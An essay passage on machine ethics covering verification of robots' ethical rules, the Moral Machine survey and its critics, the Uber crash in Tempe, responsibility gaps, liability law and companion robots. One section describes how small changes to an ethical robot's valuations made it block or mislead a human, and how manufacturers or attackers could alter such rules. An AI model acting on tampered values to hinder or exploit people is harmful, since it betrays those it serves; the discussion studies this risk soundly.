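In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), nine years after the grid experiment, Louise Dennis and Fisher asked what anyone should try to prove about such a machine. People disagree about the right thing to do in many dilemmas, which complicates any attempt to prove that the machine always does it. Dennis and Fisher found two kinds of property in their own work that they could state formally.

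One kind of verification checks whether the program correctly implements the chosen ethical theory, as the theorems about the hole do. The other checks whether the designers chose the right rules, using scenarios with a known answer. For example, the researchers had studied an uncrewed aircraft that must make an emergency landing. Its policy ranked harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. They checked every combination of available landing sites to confirm that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

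Dennis and Fisher compare this division to the one between verification and validation. Some researchers would validate a machine's ethics by asking the people it affects to approve its values and their order of priority. Dennis and Fisher argue that approval isn't enough, citing as evidence a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants.

The home can switch on the lights and tell people to leave. In a fire at night, people need the lights to see their way out. The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and the lights being on a value of −1, because lights use electricity, so evacuation had a total value of 9. The home still ruled out evacuation because it followed the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The lights being on counted as a bad consequence because of its negative value, and it was the means of escape.

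Each line of that model looks reasonable, and a resident could easily have approved it. The designers had missed the problem, and the team that built the system could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate result of the lights being on, so it is no longer a means to anything.

That probably wouldn't be enough for the simplified version they print. The principle also requires at least one intended consequence to have a positive value. The model's only intended consequences are that the lights are on and that people leave the house. Leaving has no value of its own, and safety, which has a value of 10, isn't listed as an intended consequence. The home still wouldn't evacuate people until someone added it. This supports their argument, since the second mistake is as easy to overlook as the first.

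A scenario test would catch both mistakes, because everyone agrees that a burning house should be evacuated. It would help much less with the two stand-ins at the edge of the hole, because the designers have no agreed answer to test against. The Andersons' Ethical Turing Test has the same limit. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) discusses that test alongside Dennis's model checking. The two methods complement each other, since only the test uses ethicists' judgements.

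Some newer systems check the rules while the robot is running. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a process that runs from collecting ethical requirements to building a separate subsystem that enforces them. The researchers tested it in simulation and on a real humanoid robot for rehabilitation support, and report that enforcement took negligible computing time. This approach helps when a robot meets a situation its designers did not model, but not when they collected the wrong requirements, because the subsystem will enforce those just as reliably.

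### From helpful to aggressive

A robot that can predict what will hurt a person could use the same predictions to hurt her. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with two Nao robots and a guessing game. One robot played a human who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct, and the other had the answer. In its helpful version, the second robot did nothing if the player headed for the correct button, and otherwise waved its arms to point out the correct one.

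A very small change to how the robot valued the outcomes it predicted made it competitive. It went to the correct button itself and ignored the player, sometimes blocking the player's way. Another equally small change made it aggressive. It pointed the player towards the wrong button, although it gained nothing by this, and kept still if the player was already heading there. Neither change altered the parts that predicted what the player would do.

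Vanderelst and Winfield call this result "hardly surprising", but it changed their view of the field. In Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), Winfield had already wondered whether ethical robots might open a Pandora's box. He worried then that people might feel obliged to give such robots rights, but he thought the benefits far outweighed the hazards. In a first version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) still advocated ethical robots, as long as governance and legislation prevented their misuse. By 2018 they had concluded that, even with strong governance, the risks raised serious doubts about letting safety-critical robots such as driverless cars make ethical decisions.

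They describe three ways a robot's ethics could go wrong. A manufacturer might build in subtle unethical behaviour to exploit its customers. An owner or technician might choose harmful settings, by mistake or on purpose. Worst of all, an attacker might alter the rules of a whole fleet of cars. To prevent bad settings, they recommend giving users no control over a robot's ethics, which would rule out the tunable care robot that Ramanayake and Nallur proposed. They think encryption and similar protections would not stop the most determined attackers.

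Vanderelst and Winfield's argument seems to count against prediction more than against ethics. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk in order to avoid them, whether or not it has an ethical layer, and an attacker could misuse those predictions too. Vanderelst and Winfield grant that ordinary robots are also vulnerable, but reply that an ethical robot is far easier to turn into a weapon because its behaviour depends on a small number of rules. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it, since they altered only a robot with an ethical layer.

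Spreading a robot's ethical rules through its whole controller might protect them from attack, but it would also make them much harder to verify. Dennis and colleagues wanted the rules in a separate component because a small component is easier to check. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a robot whose values adapt to its users could keep rechecking its rules against standard scenarios and flag any rules that look wrong. This might also detect tampering, as long as the attacker doesn't change the scenarios.

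In dependability terms, an attacker's change to a robot is a loss of integrity, so an engineer can treat it as a security failure and work to prevent it. A manufacturer's change is harder to classify. If a company specifies a care robot that steers lonely residents towards the company's paid services, a robot that does this is delivering correct service, and a model checker could prove that it does so at every opportunity.

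## Asking the public whom a driverless car should spare

Winfield's team left out a rule for choosing between two people in equal danger because they thought ethicists should supply it. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) put this kind of question to the public instead. Visitors to their website saw a driverless car that was certain to kill someone and chose what it should do. Awad and colleagues argued that neither engineers nor ethicists could settle the matter alone, since people who reject a car's rules can refuse to buy it.

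The website opened in June 2016 and eventually ran in ten languages. Each scenario had two groups of one to five characters, and the visitor chose which group the car would kill. In one example, the car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

The scenarios varied nine attributes. Six described the characters: their species (human or pet), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three were whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether a group was inside or outside the car, and whether the car had to swerve to spare it. A session had 13 scenarios, two for each of the six character attributes and one that was completely random. Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

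### How the experiment measures a preference

Each scenario mixed several attributes, so Awad and colleagues used a statistical method called conjoint analysis to separate their effects. The effect of an attribute is the difference between how often people spared characters who had it and how often they spared characters with the opposite attribute, averaged over the other attributes. If visitors spare a group 75% of the time when it is the larger one and 25% when it is the smaller, the effect of size is 50 percentage points. If they ignored size, the effect would be zero.

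The actual effect of age was 49 points in favour of the young, so visitors spared the younger group about three times out of four. This figure doesn't show how many visitors wanted age to count. An effect of about this size could arise if every visitor spared the young three times out of four, or if half always spared the young and the other half ignored age, sparing the young about half the time by chance.

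The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Weaker preferences favored women, fit people and people of higher status. Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and none of these six characteristics reversed a preference. For example, men and women both preferred to spare women, but women did so more strongly.

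Preferences differed more between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern. People in the Southern cluster also favoured women and fit characters more strongly, and had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

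Visitors from countries with more economic inequality showed a stronger preference for sparing high-status characters. This makes adapting cars to local opinion awkward, since a manufacturer who did so would sell the cars most likely to sacrifice a homeless person in the countries with the widest gap between rich and poor. Awad and colleagues don't recommend this. They say that manufacturers and policymakers should at least know about such preferences, and that public opinion should not necessarily decide policy.

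Awad and colleagues also warn that visitors to their site chose to take part and may not represent their countries. The standard error for the age effect is only 0.08 points, but it measures random variation, and another 40 million decisions from the same sort of people would not correct a bias in who visits the site. They were somewhat reassured that countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers more similar to American ones. This suggests the answers were not just noise, but visitors could share their country's culture and still be younger or richer than most people in it. They add that the sample probably resembles the people who will buy driverless cars first. That is useful for predicting sales, but the cars could also hit people who don't buy them.

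### An option to treat people equally

Visitors to the website could not say that a car should ignore gender or age. Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this made people seem more willing to discriminate than they are. They surveyed 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in Britain. One group had to choose whom the car should kill, and the other could also answer that the car should treat both lives equally.

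Bigman and Gray asked people eight questions about whom a driverless car should spare. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% would save women, but 97.9% chose to treat both equally when they had that option. With the same option, about 80% chose to treat children and the elderly equally, and equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

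In a reply published alongside the paper, Awad and colleagues objected that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. They pointed out that wording the third as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have been just as accurate and much less attractive. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this with a second survey of 843 Americans, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Awad and colleagues calculated that support for equality had fallen by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions.

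The reply also included unpublished data from the original website. After their 13 decisions, visitors could set a slider for each attribute, with the midpoint meaning that the attribute should not count. Among 585,531 users, the most common setting for gender, fitness and status was the midpoint. Most still favoured saving humans, more lives, the young and pedestrians who crossed legally. But each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which had not included an option for equal treatment. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only the sliders that people had moved. This check leaves out untouched estimates, but users whose sliders started far from the midpoint may still have stopped short of it.

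The two teams disagree less than their exchange suggests. Both sets of data support saving more lives and ignoring gender, fitness and status. They differ mainly on age. Most people in the British and American samples chose to treat young and old equally, while the slider users favoured the young. Neither method seems good enough to settle the question. A German government commission had already sided with equal treatment in 2017, when it prohibited any choice based on personal features such as age.

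### Judging a robot and a person in the same dilemma

Participants in the Moral Machine chose what a driverless car should do, and people might choose differently for a human driver. In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues tested this kind of difference in two online experiments with 316 participants. According to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), they used a dilemma in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save four. Participants expected the sacrifice more from a robot than from a human, and they blamed the robot more for not making it.

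Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found a similar asymmetry in three further studies. People blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed a human more for acting. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found that both Japanese and American participants blamed robots more for failing to intervene. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* also cites more than 80 experiments which found that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by their intentions.

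The difference may not hold for every robot. *Robots in the moral loop* reports that it weakens when the robot looks or behaves more like a human. The title of a partial replication with care robots, *Humans and robots are nearly ethically equivalent*, suggests a much smaller difference than Malle's group found.

If the asymmetry does apply to cars, a manufacturer can't predict how people will judge a car from what they would forgive in a driver. People might sympathize with a driver who froze at the wheel but not forgive a car that did the same. This could be reasonable, because the driver had half a second to react and the programmers had years to plan. However, *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which people wanted a driverless car to stay in its lane and brake hard by default, even when another action would lead to a better outcome. This is hard to reconcile with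 the idea that people judge machines only by results. Perhaps they regard emergency braking as a way of acting, or don't trust the car to know that swerving would be better.

### What a majority can justify

Suppose a perfect survey showed that most people want cars to spare children before the elderly. To conclude that cars should do so, we would need another premise, such as that a car ought to follow the majority's preference about whom to kill. We can't get that premise from the survey, however many people take part.

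One defence of the premise treats public opinion as evidence of what is right. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that this uses survey data as a proxy for moral facts. It notes that Awad described the experiment's original purpose as purely descriptive, but also quotes a proposal to use the data to automate decisions by aggregating people's opinions. The same problem arises if researchers use the experiment as a benchmark. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) and *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) put its dilemmas to language models, the latter after giving them personas. Even an exact match with the public's answers would show only that a model agrees with the public, and Delphi's training on crowd workers' verdicts could achieve no more than that.

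Bigman and Gray offer a good counterexample. If the website had forced visitors to choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but few people would take that as a reason to build racist cars. Anyone who would reject the result for race but accept it for age needs a reason to treat the two differently. One possible reason is that everyone who lives long enough is young and later old, so a rule that favours the young could benefit everyone at some point. But that is a moral argument, and its strength doesn't depend on the survey's result.

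I think most democrats would say a better defence is that people who share the roads are entitled to a say in the rules, whether or not they are right. But a majority's say usually has limits. *What should AI see?* (2022) warns that following majority intuitions could lead to systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities. What the majority prefers can also depend on the position people imagine themselves in. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, asked participants to answer as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Preferences differed strongly between these positions. Participants tended to protect whoever they imagined being, although they became more willing to save the greater number as more lives were at stake. Somebody therefore has to decide which position the public should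 vote from.

Awad and colleagues mostly rely on a more practical premise, that people won't buy driverless cars or tolerate them on the roads if they find the rules unacceptable. This premise makes public opinion a constraint on policy but doesn't show that the public is right. It also requires predicting how people will react to real deaths, and Awad and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may change once cars have killed identifiable people.

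### The German rules

In 2017, the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published a report that Awad and colleagues called the first official guidance on such choices. Rule 7 gives human life priority over animal life in a dilemma. Rule 9 prohibits distinctions by personal features, but leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. It also forbids people who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who are not involved. On a natural reading, a car may not swerve onto the pavement and kill one pedestrian to save its five passengers, even if it may count lives in other cases.

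Awad and colleagues point out that the ban on considering age conflicts with their visitors' strong preference for sparing the young, and they expect a severe backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child in a dilemma. Bigman and Gray cite the same rule as an example of the equal treatment that most of their participants wanted. The popularity of the commission's rule thus depends on how researchers ask the question.

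An engineer could test part of Rule 9 by running the same simulated crash twice, replacing an adult with a child in the second run, and recording a failure if the car's choice of victim changed. Bigman and Gray suggest that a car could comply by not detecting age. But recognising children is useful, because a child on the pavement may run into the road and the car should slow down early. The engineer would have to let the software use age to predict movement but not to choose a victim.

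An 80-year-old is generally more likely than a 20-year-old to die from the same impact. A car that minimised expected deaths and accounted for this frailty would therefore tend to steer towards the younger person, even though nobody had programmed it to favour the old. The website's visitors wanted the opposite. If the car ignored frailty, it would treat the two people alike but might cause more deaths. The engineer can measure both results, but she needs someone to decide whether "equal treatment" means giving each life equal weight or ignoring age.

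### Dividing risk in ordinary driving

Critics of such dilemmas object that they are rare and unlike real driving. The website's dilemmas assumed that the car could identify everyone exactly and predict with certainty which group would die. Real cars have uncertain sensors and predictions, and Awad and colleagues accept that their assumptions were technologically unrealistic. In their brake-failure example, a dependability engineer would probably spend money on a second braking system before considering what should happen to the three passengers. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* argues that current debates about driverless cars encourage problematic expectations of the cars.

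Awad and colleagues reply that nobody knows how often such dilemmas occur, because drivers who die can't report them and survivors may not have noticed one. They add that society needs to agree on a rule however rare the cases are. That is true, but the frequency still matters for deciding how much effort the rule deserves. Their stronger reply is that a car has to divide risk among the people around it whenever it chooses a speed or a position in the lane, long before a crash is unavoidable.

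*An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023), by Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp, presents an early planner that makes this division explicit. The planner generates possible paths for the car and predicts where other road users may go. For each path, it estimates every person's risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. It then compares the paths using a combination of five principles: keeping the total risk low, giving priority to whoever is worst off, treating people equally, taking account of responsibility for the risk, and keeping every risk below an acceptable maximum. The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios.

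An invented example shows how the principles can conflict. A car comes up behind a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the other lane. If it passes close to the cyclist, it has a 10 in a million chance of hitting her, and the harm would be 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, so her risk is 8 in a million. The other figures come from the same kind of calculation:

| Car's choice | Risk to cyclist (per million) | Risk to passenger (per million) | Total |
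| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass close to the cyclist | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Pass wide, nearer the lorry | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Wait behind the cyclist | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Waiting is safest for both of them. But a planner that only minimised risk would wait behind every bicycle, so somebody has to decide how much risk a faster journey is worth. If the car overtakes, passing close gives the lower total risk, while passing wide is better for the person at greater risk. Limiting each person's risk to 6 in a million would rule out passing close. Without a limit, the choice depends on the weights. A planner that minimised a weighted sum of the total risk and the difference between the two people's risks would pass close only if it weighted the total more than seven times as heavily as the difference.

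Dependability engineering can improve every number in this table except the maximum and the weights. The Moral Machine's data can't supply those, because its visitors never saw a probability. Newer surveys could ask about risk directly, but the answers may depend on how much people know. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports that more drivers preferred swerving when the outcome was uncertain than when the risk was stated.

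Some researchers have tried to make the questions more realistic. *How does the method change what we measure?* compares virtual reality with written surveys, and says that such studies are not meant to be a blueprint for how cars behave. *Goodness behind a wheel* uses realistic traffic simulations that vary the driver's character and the action as well as the consequences. It describes a "hybrid" approach, in which researchers combine the public's intuitions with expert judgement. This could catch some mistakes that either group would make alone. But if the public wants the car to give the cyclist more room and the experts prefer the lower total, somebody still has to decide which group to overrule.

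## A fatal crash and the question of who is responsible

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a main road, away from any crosswalk. Unlike the cars in the Moral Machine, which could identify everyone in front of them, this car never recognised her as a pedestrian. It was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

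The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records and cameras and from tests at the site, and published the details in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away and travelling at 44 miles per hour. It used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified whatever it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or an unknown object, and then predicted where that object would go:

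| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Along the next lane and none in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's lane |
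| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. As Herzberg walked across the road, it therefore treated her as a series of new objects, most of which seemed to be standing still. It also based its predictions on the type of object, so it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Uber's engineers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian. The software could still have predicted such a crossing from Herzberg's speed, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

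The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and Vasquez time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. When it ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

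According to the NTSB, about six seconds before the crash Vasquez looked down towards where she had put her phone, and she looked up again about one second before impact. The phone was streaming a television show. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet connected to the driving system, but the tablet's records show no activity at the time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

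The Volvo also had a factory-fitted automatic braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results may overstate the system's performance, since the simulation assumed ideal sensors. Slowing to below 10 miles per hour would also have required a reduction of more than 30, but the NTSB gives the system's maximum reduction for pedestrians as 28. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

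### Faults in the software and in the company

A dependability analyst could describe much of this as a sequence of fault, error and failure. The fault was that the software routinely discarded an object's history. This produced an error, the prediction that Herzberg would stay still or move along her lane. The resulting service failure was that the car did not brake for her.

Yet the system reported no malfunction during the trip, and once it recognised the emergency, it did what its designers intended. The more serious fault was in the specification, which left out pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. Uber knew about such pedestrians, since its test drivers met them on the road and it trained those drivers with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers.

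The analyst could also estimate what each repair would have achieved. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. If the brakes had reached full force immediately, the car would have needed about 21 metres to stop. Real brakes take a few tenths of a second to build up force, so it would probably still have hit Herzberg, but much more slowly. If Uber had removed only the one-second delay, the car would still have been doing about 35 miles per hour when it reached her, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, quadrupled the limit and let the car brake hard to make a collision less severe. It also kept Volvo's braking system switched on, after changing the frequency of its own radar.

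The investigators also found that the Uber division that ran the tests had no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. In the autumn of 2017, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars, reasoning that a new tablet made the second person's job easier. It had a camera pointed at each driver but rarely reviewed the recordings, even though it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in the year before the crash. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as it becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving.

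Avižienis and colleagues would probably classify the decisions to disable the brakes and reduce the crew as deliberate faults without malice. Each had a reason but removed a safeguard that another part of the system needed.

### What the investigation left open

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The NTSB does not assign blame, so these findings do not rank the parties by guilt. US law also prevents anyone from using its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

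An engineer can treat Vasquez's inattention as a predictable weakness and add a second driver or an alarm to compensate, and a court can still find it a breach of duty. These views are compatible, because Uber should have expected some drivers to look away, and Vasquez should still have watched the road.

Blame depends on who owed what to whom, as well as on what caused the crash. Vasquez owed everyone on the road her attention. Uber arguably owed them obvious safeguards in its test, since they had never agreed to take part, and it owed Vasquez a job that a person could realistically do for hours at night. Arizona let companies test such cars without applying for permission, as long as someone was inside, so it had done little to protect the public.

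Herzberg also had a duty under Arizona law to give way to traffic, and signs near the spot directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. But the central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a path to the road. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. Arizona law also requires drivers to take care not to hit any pedestrian, and that duty would be of little use if it protected only people who crossed in the right place.

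Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. In March 2019, Arizona prosecutors announced they had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported. Because of the settlement and the plea, no trial court weighed her conduct against Uber's.

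### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that for certain machines, nobody would deserve the blame even after a full trial. Andreas Matthias gave this problem its name in 2004. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for something only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
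2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she answers for it when it works as specified, and the manufacturer answers for it when it doesn't.
3. A machine that keeps learning while it works changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
4. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible for those actions.

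Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work. One of his examples is a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Another is a robot dog that learns to save battery power by galloping, and runs into a child.

The third premise is the most vulnerable. The manufacturer of the dog can't predict that the dog will hit this child on this afternoon, but can predict that a heavy toy that experiments with its gait will sometimes hit someone. Matthias considers such statistical knowledge and dismisses it because it doesn't guarantee that the machine will make no errors. But people often answer for risks without knowing who will suffer from them, as drunk drivers do. In a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might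 be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly warning of the dangers, and that concession could cover many of the cases that worry people.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to weapons and draws a stronger conclusion. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because we owe our enemies at least that much respect. He then argues that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less responsible its programmers and commanders are for what it does, and that the machine itself cannot be held responsible either. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

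Sparrow accepts that nobody may be to blame for some accidental deaths in war, and objects only to weapons for which this is typical. He thinks requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop this requirement as the human becomes a disadvantage. Some critics reject his first premise, arguing that respect for the dead doesn't require an individual culprit for each death and that the important question is whether the risks were fairly distributed.

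### Testing the argument on Tempe

The responsibility gap that Matthias describes is hard to find in the Tempe crash. People at Uber made the decisions that mattered most, which were to discard an object's history, delay the brakes, switch off Volvo's system and send out one driver instead of two. The NTSB's account doesn't suggest that the car had learned any of this on the road. Individual misclassifications were harder to predict, but Uber knew that an experimental system would make mistakes, which is why it put a person in the car.

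This doesn't refute Matthias, since Tempe isn't the kind of case he had in mind. His argument would be much stronger if Uber had kept every safeguard and employed two attentive drivers, and a car that learned on the road had still killed someone in a way no competent engineer could have foreseen. But investigators should turn to his explanation last, after looking for decisions like the ones in Tempe.

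Even in Tempe, it is hard to say who at Uber was to blame. The engineer who delayed the brakes may have assumed the driver would be watching. The manager who removed the second driver may have assumed the software could cope with pedestrians. If so, each made a defensible choice, but relied on a safeguard that a colleague was weakening. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*, and it is much older than learning machines.

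Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, therefore argue that Matthias described only one of several problems, and that organisations can cause them as well as algorithms. They distinguish four gaps:

- A *culpability gap* exists when nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm.
- A *moral accountability gap* exists when people can't explain to each other why they acted as they did, for instance when a doctor can't explain a diagnosis that came from software.
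- A *public accountability gap* exists when citizens can't get an explanation for decisions by public bodies.
- An *active responsibility gap* exists when the people who design or use a system are not aware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

The last of these gaps fits Tempe best, because even before the crash, no one at Uber had the sole job of asking whether the remaining safeguards were enough. Punishing someone afterwards would not have filled that gap, though the prospect of punishment might have given managers a reason to fill it. In discussing culpability, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly argue that people who can always avoid blame have less incentive to be careful.

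### Blame for the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that people will blame the wrong person when responsibility is unclear. She calls the operator of an automated system a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator may have had little control over what went wrong.

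The legal outcome in Tempe looks like an example of what Elish describes, because the only person convicted was the one in the driving seat. It is an imperfect example, since Vasquez had more control than Elish's argument assumes. She could have braked at any time, and she knew that Uber prohibited phones. But the argument still applies if an operator who is partly at fault carries more of the blame than she deserves, and the prosecutors' decisions at least raise the suspicion that Vasquez did.

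A common reply to the responsibility gap is to assign responsibility in advance. In one version, a machine has no right to act on its own behalf, so whoever sets it to work must first accept responsibility for what it does. Arkin's responsibility advisor put the same idea into software for armed robots. But Vasquez had also accepted a duty in advance, to watch the road and take over in an emergency, and Uber had given her that duty in conditions where people predictably fail at it. Assigning responsibility can therefore create a crumple zone if the person lacks the means to do the job.

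Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour *meaningful human control*, which requires a system to fit the reasons and abilities of the people involved. They think the responsibility gaps are real and solvable, but doubt that a single technical or legal reform would be enough. By their standard, a driver who can press the brake but can't be expected to stay alert doesn't have meaningful control. An engineer could test part of this by measuring how long drivers stay attentive, but someone would still have to decide how many lapses make it unfair to rely on them.

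### How the law assigns responsibility

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility away from the person in the driving seat. Once the government has authorised a car to drive itself, a company is responsible for how it does so. The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as dangerous driving that occur while the system is in control, but must take over when the car signals them to. Under a 2018 act, the insurer first compensates the victims of a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

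The 2024 Act would not have protected Vasquez, however, because its immunity covers only cars that can drive safely without monitoring, and hers needed constant monitoring. The law thus removes the crumple zone for users of finished cars but not for test drivers, who supervise the least reliable cars.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm from defective products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable even if they were not careless, and it explicitly counts software as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and in some complex cases they can presume that a product was defective. They must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. This resolves much of Matthias's worry about money, because the manufacturer of the galloping dog might have to pay for the child's injuries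 whether or not it could have predicted them. It doesn't resolve his worry about blame, because paying under such a rule isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found a driver about two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in Florida. The driver had been using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires constant supervision, when he reached for a phone he had dropped. His car ran off the end of a road and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

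To divide responsibility two-thirds to one-third, the jurors had to judge how far the driver and the company had each fallen short of what they owed to two people standing beside a parked car. An engineer could have told them that the crash would not have happened if the driver had watched the road, and that a different design might also have prevented it, but those facts don't determine each party's share.

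## Companion robots for people with dementia

The crashes in Tempe and Florida led to arguments about who was responsible, but with Paro, a robot shaped like a baby harp seal, people disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. AIST, a Japanese research institute, developed Paro for therapy with older people. The robot has fur, weighs about as much as a newborn baby and can sense when someone holds, strokes or hits it. It moves its tail and flippers, opens and closes its eyes, makes sounds like a real seal pup and can learn to respond to its name.

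An engineer could write all of this into a specification and test it. Suppose Paro passes every test, and a woman with dementia who holds it each afternoon comes to believe that it is alive and fond of her. She is calmer when she holds it, and the engineer has nothing to fix. Some philosophers would still say that the people who gave her the robot have wronged her.

### Comfort from a false belief

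In *The march of the robot dogs*, Robert Sparrow argued that making robot pets is unethical if it relies on or encourages delusions about them. He developed the argument with Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant, in *In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006). They accept that some people will feel loved by a robot and be happier for it, and that this is good if nothing else changes. But they think most of these people will feel loved only because they wrongly believe the robot has feelings. They argue that most of us want to be loved, and that a false belief that we are loved doesn't satisfy that want.

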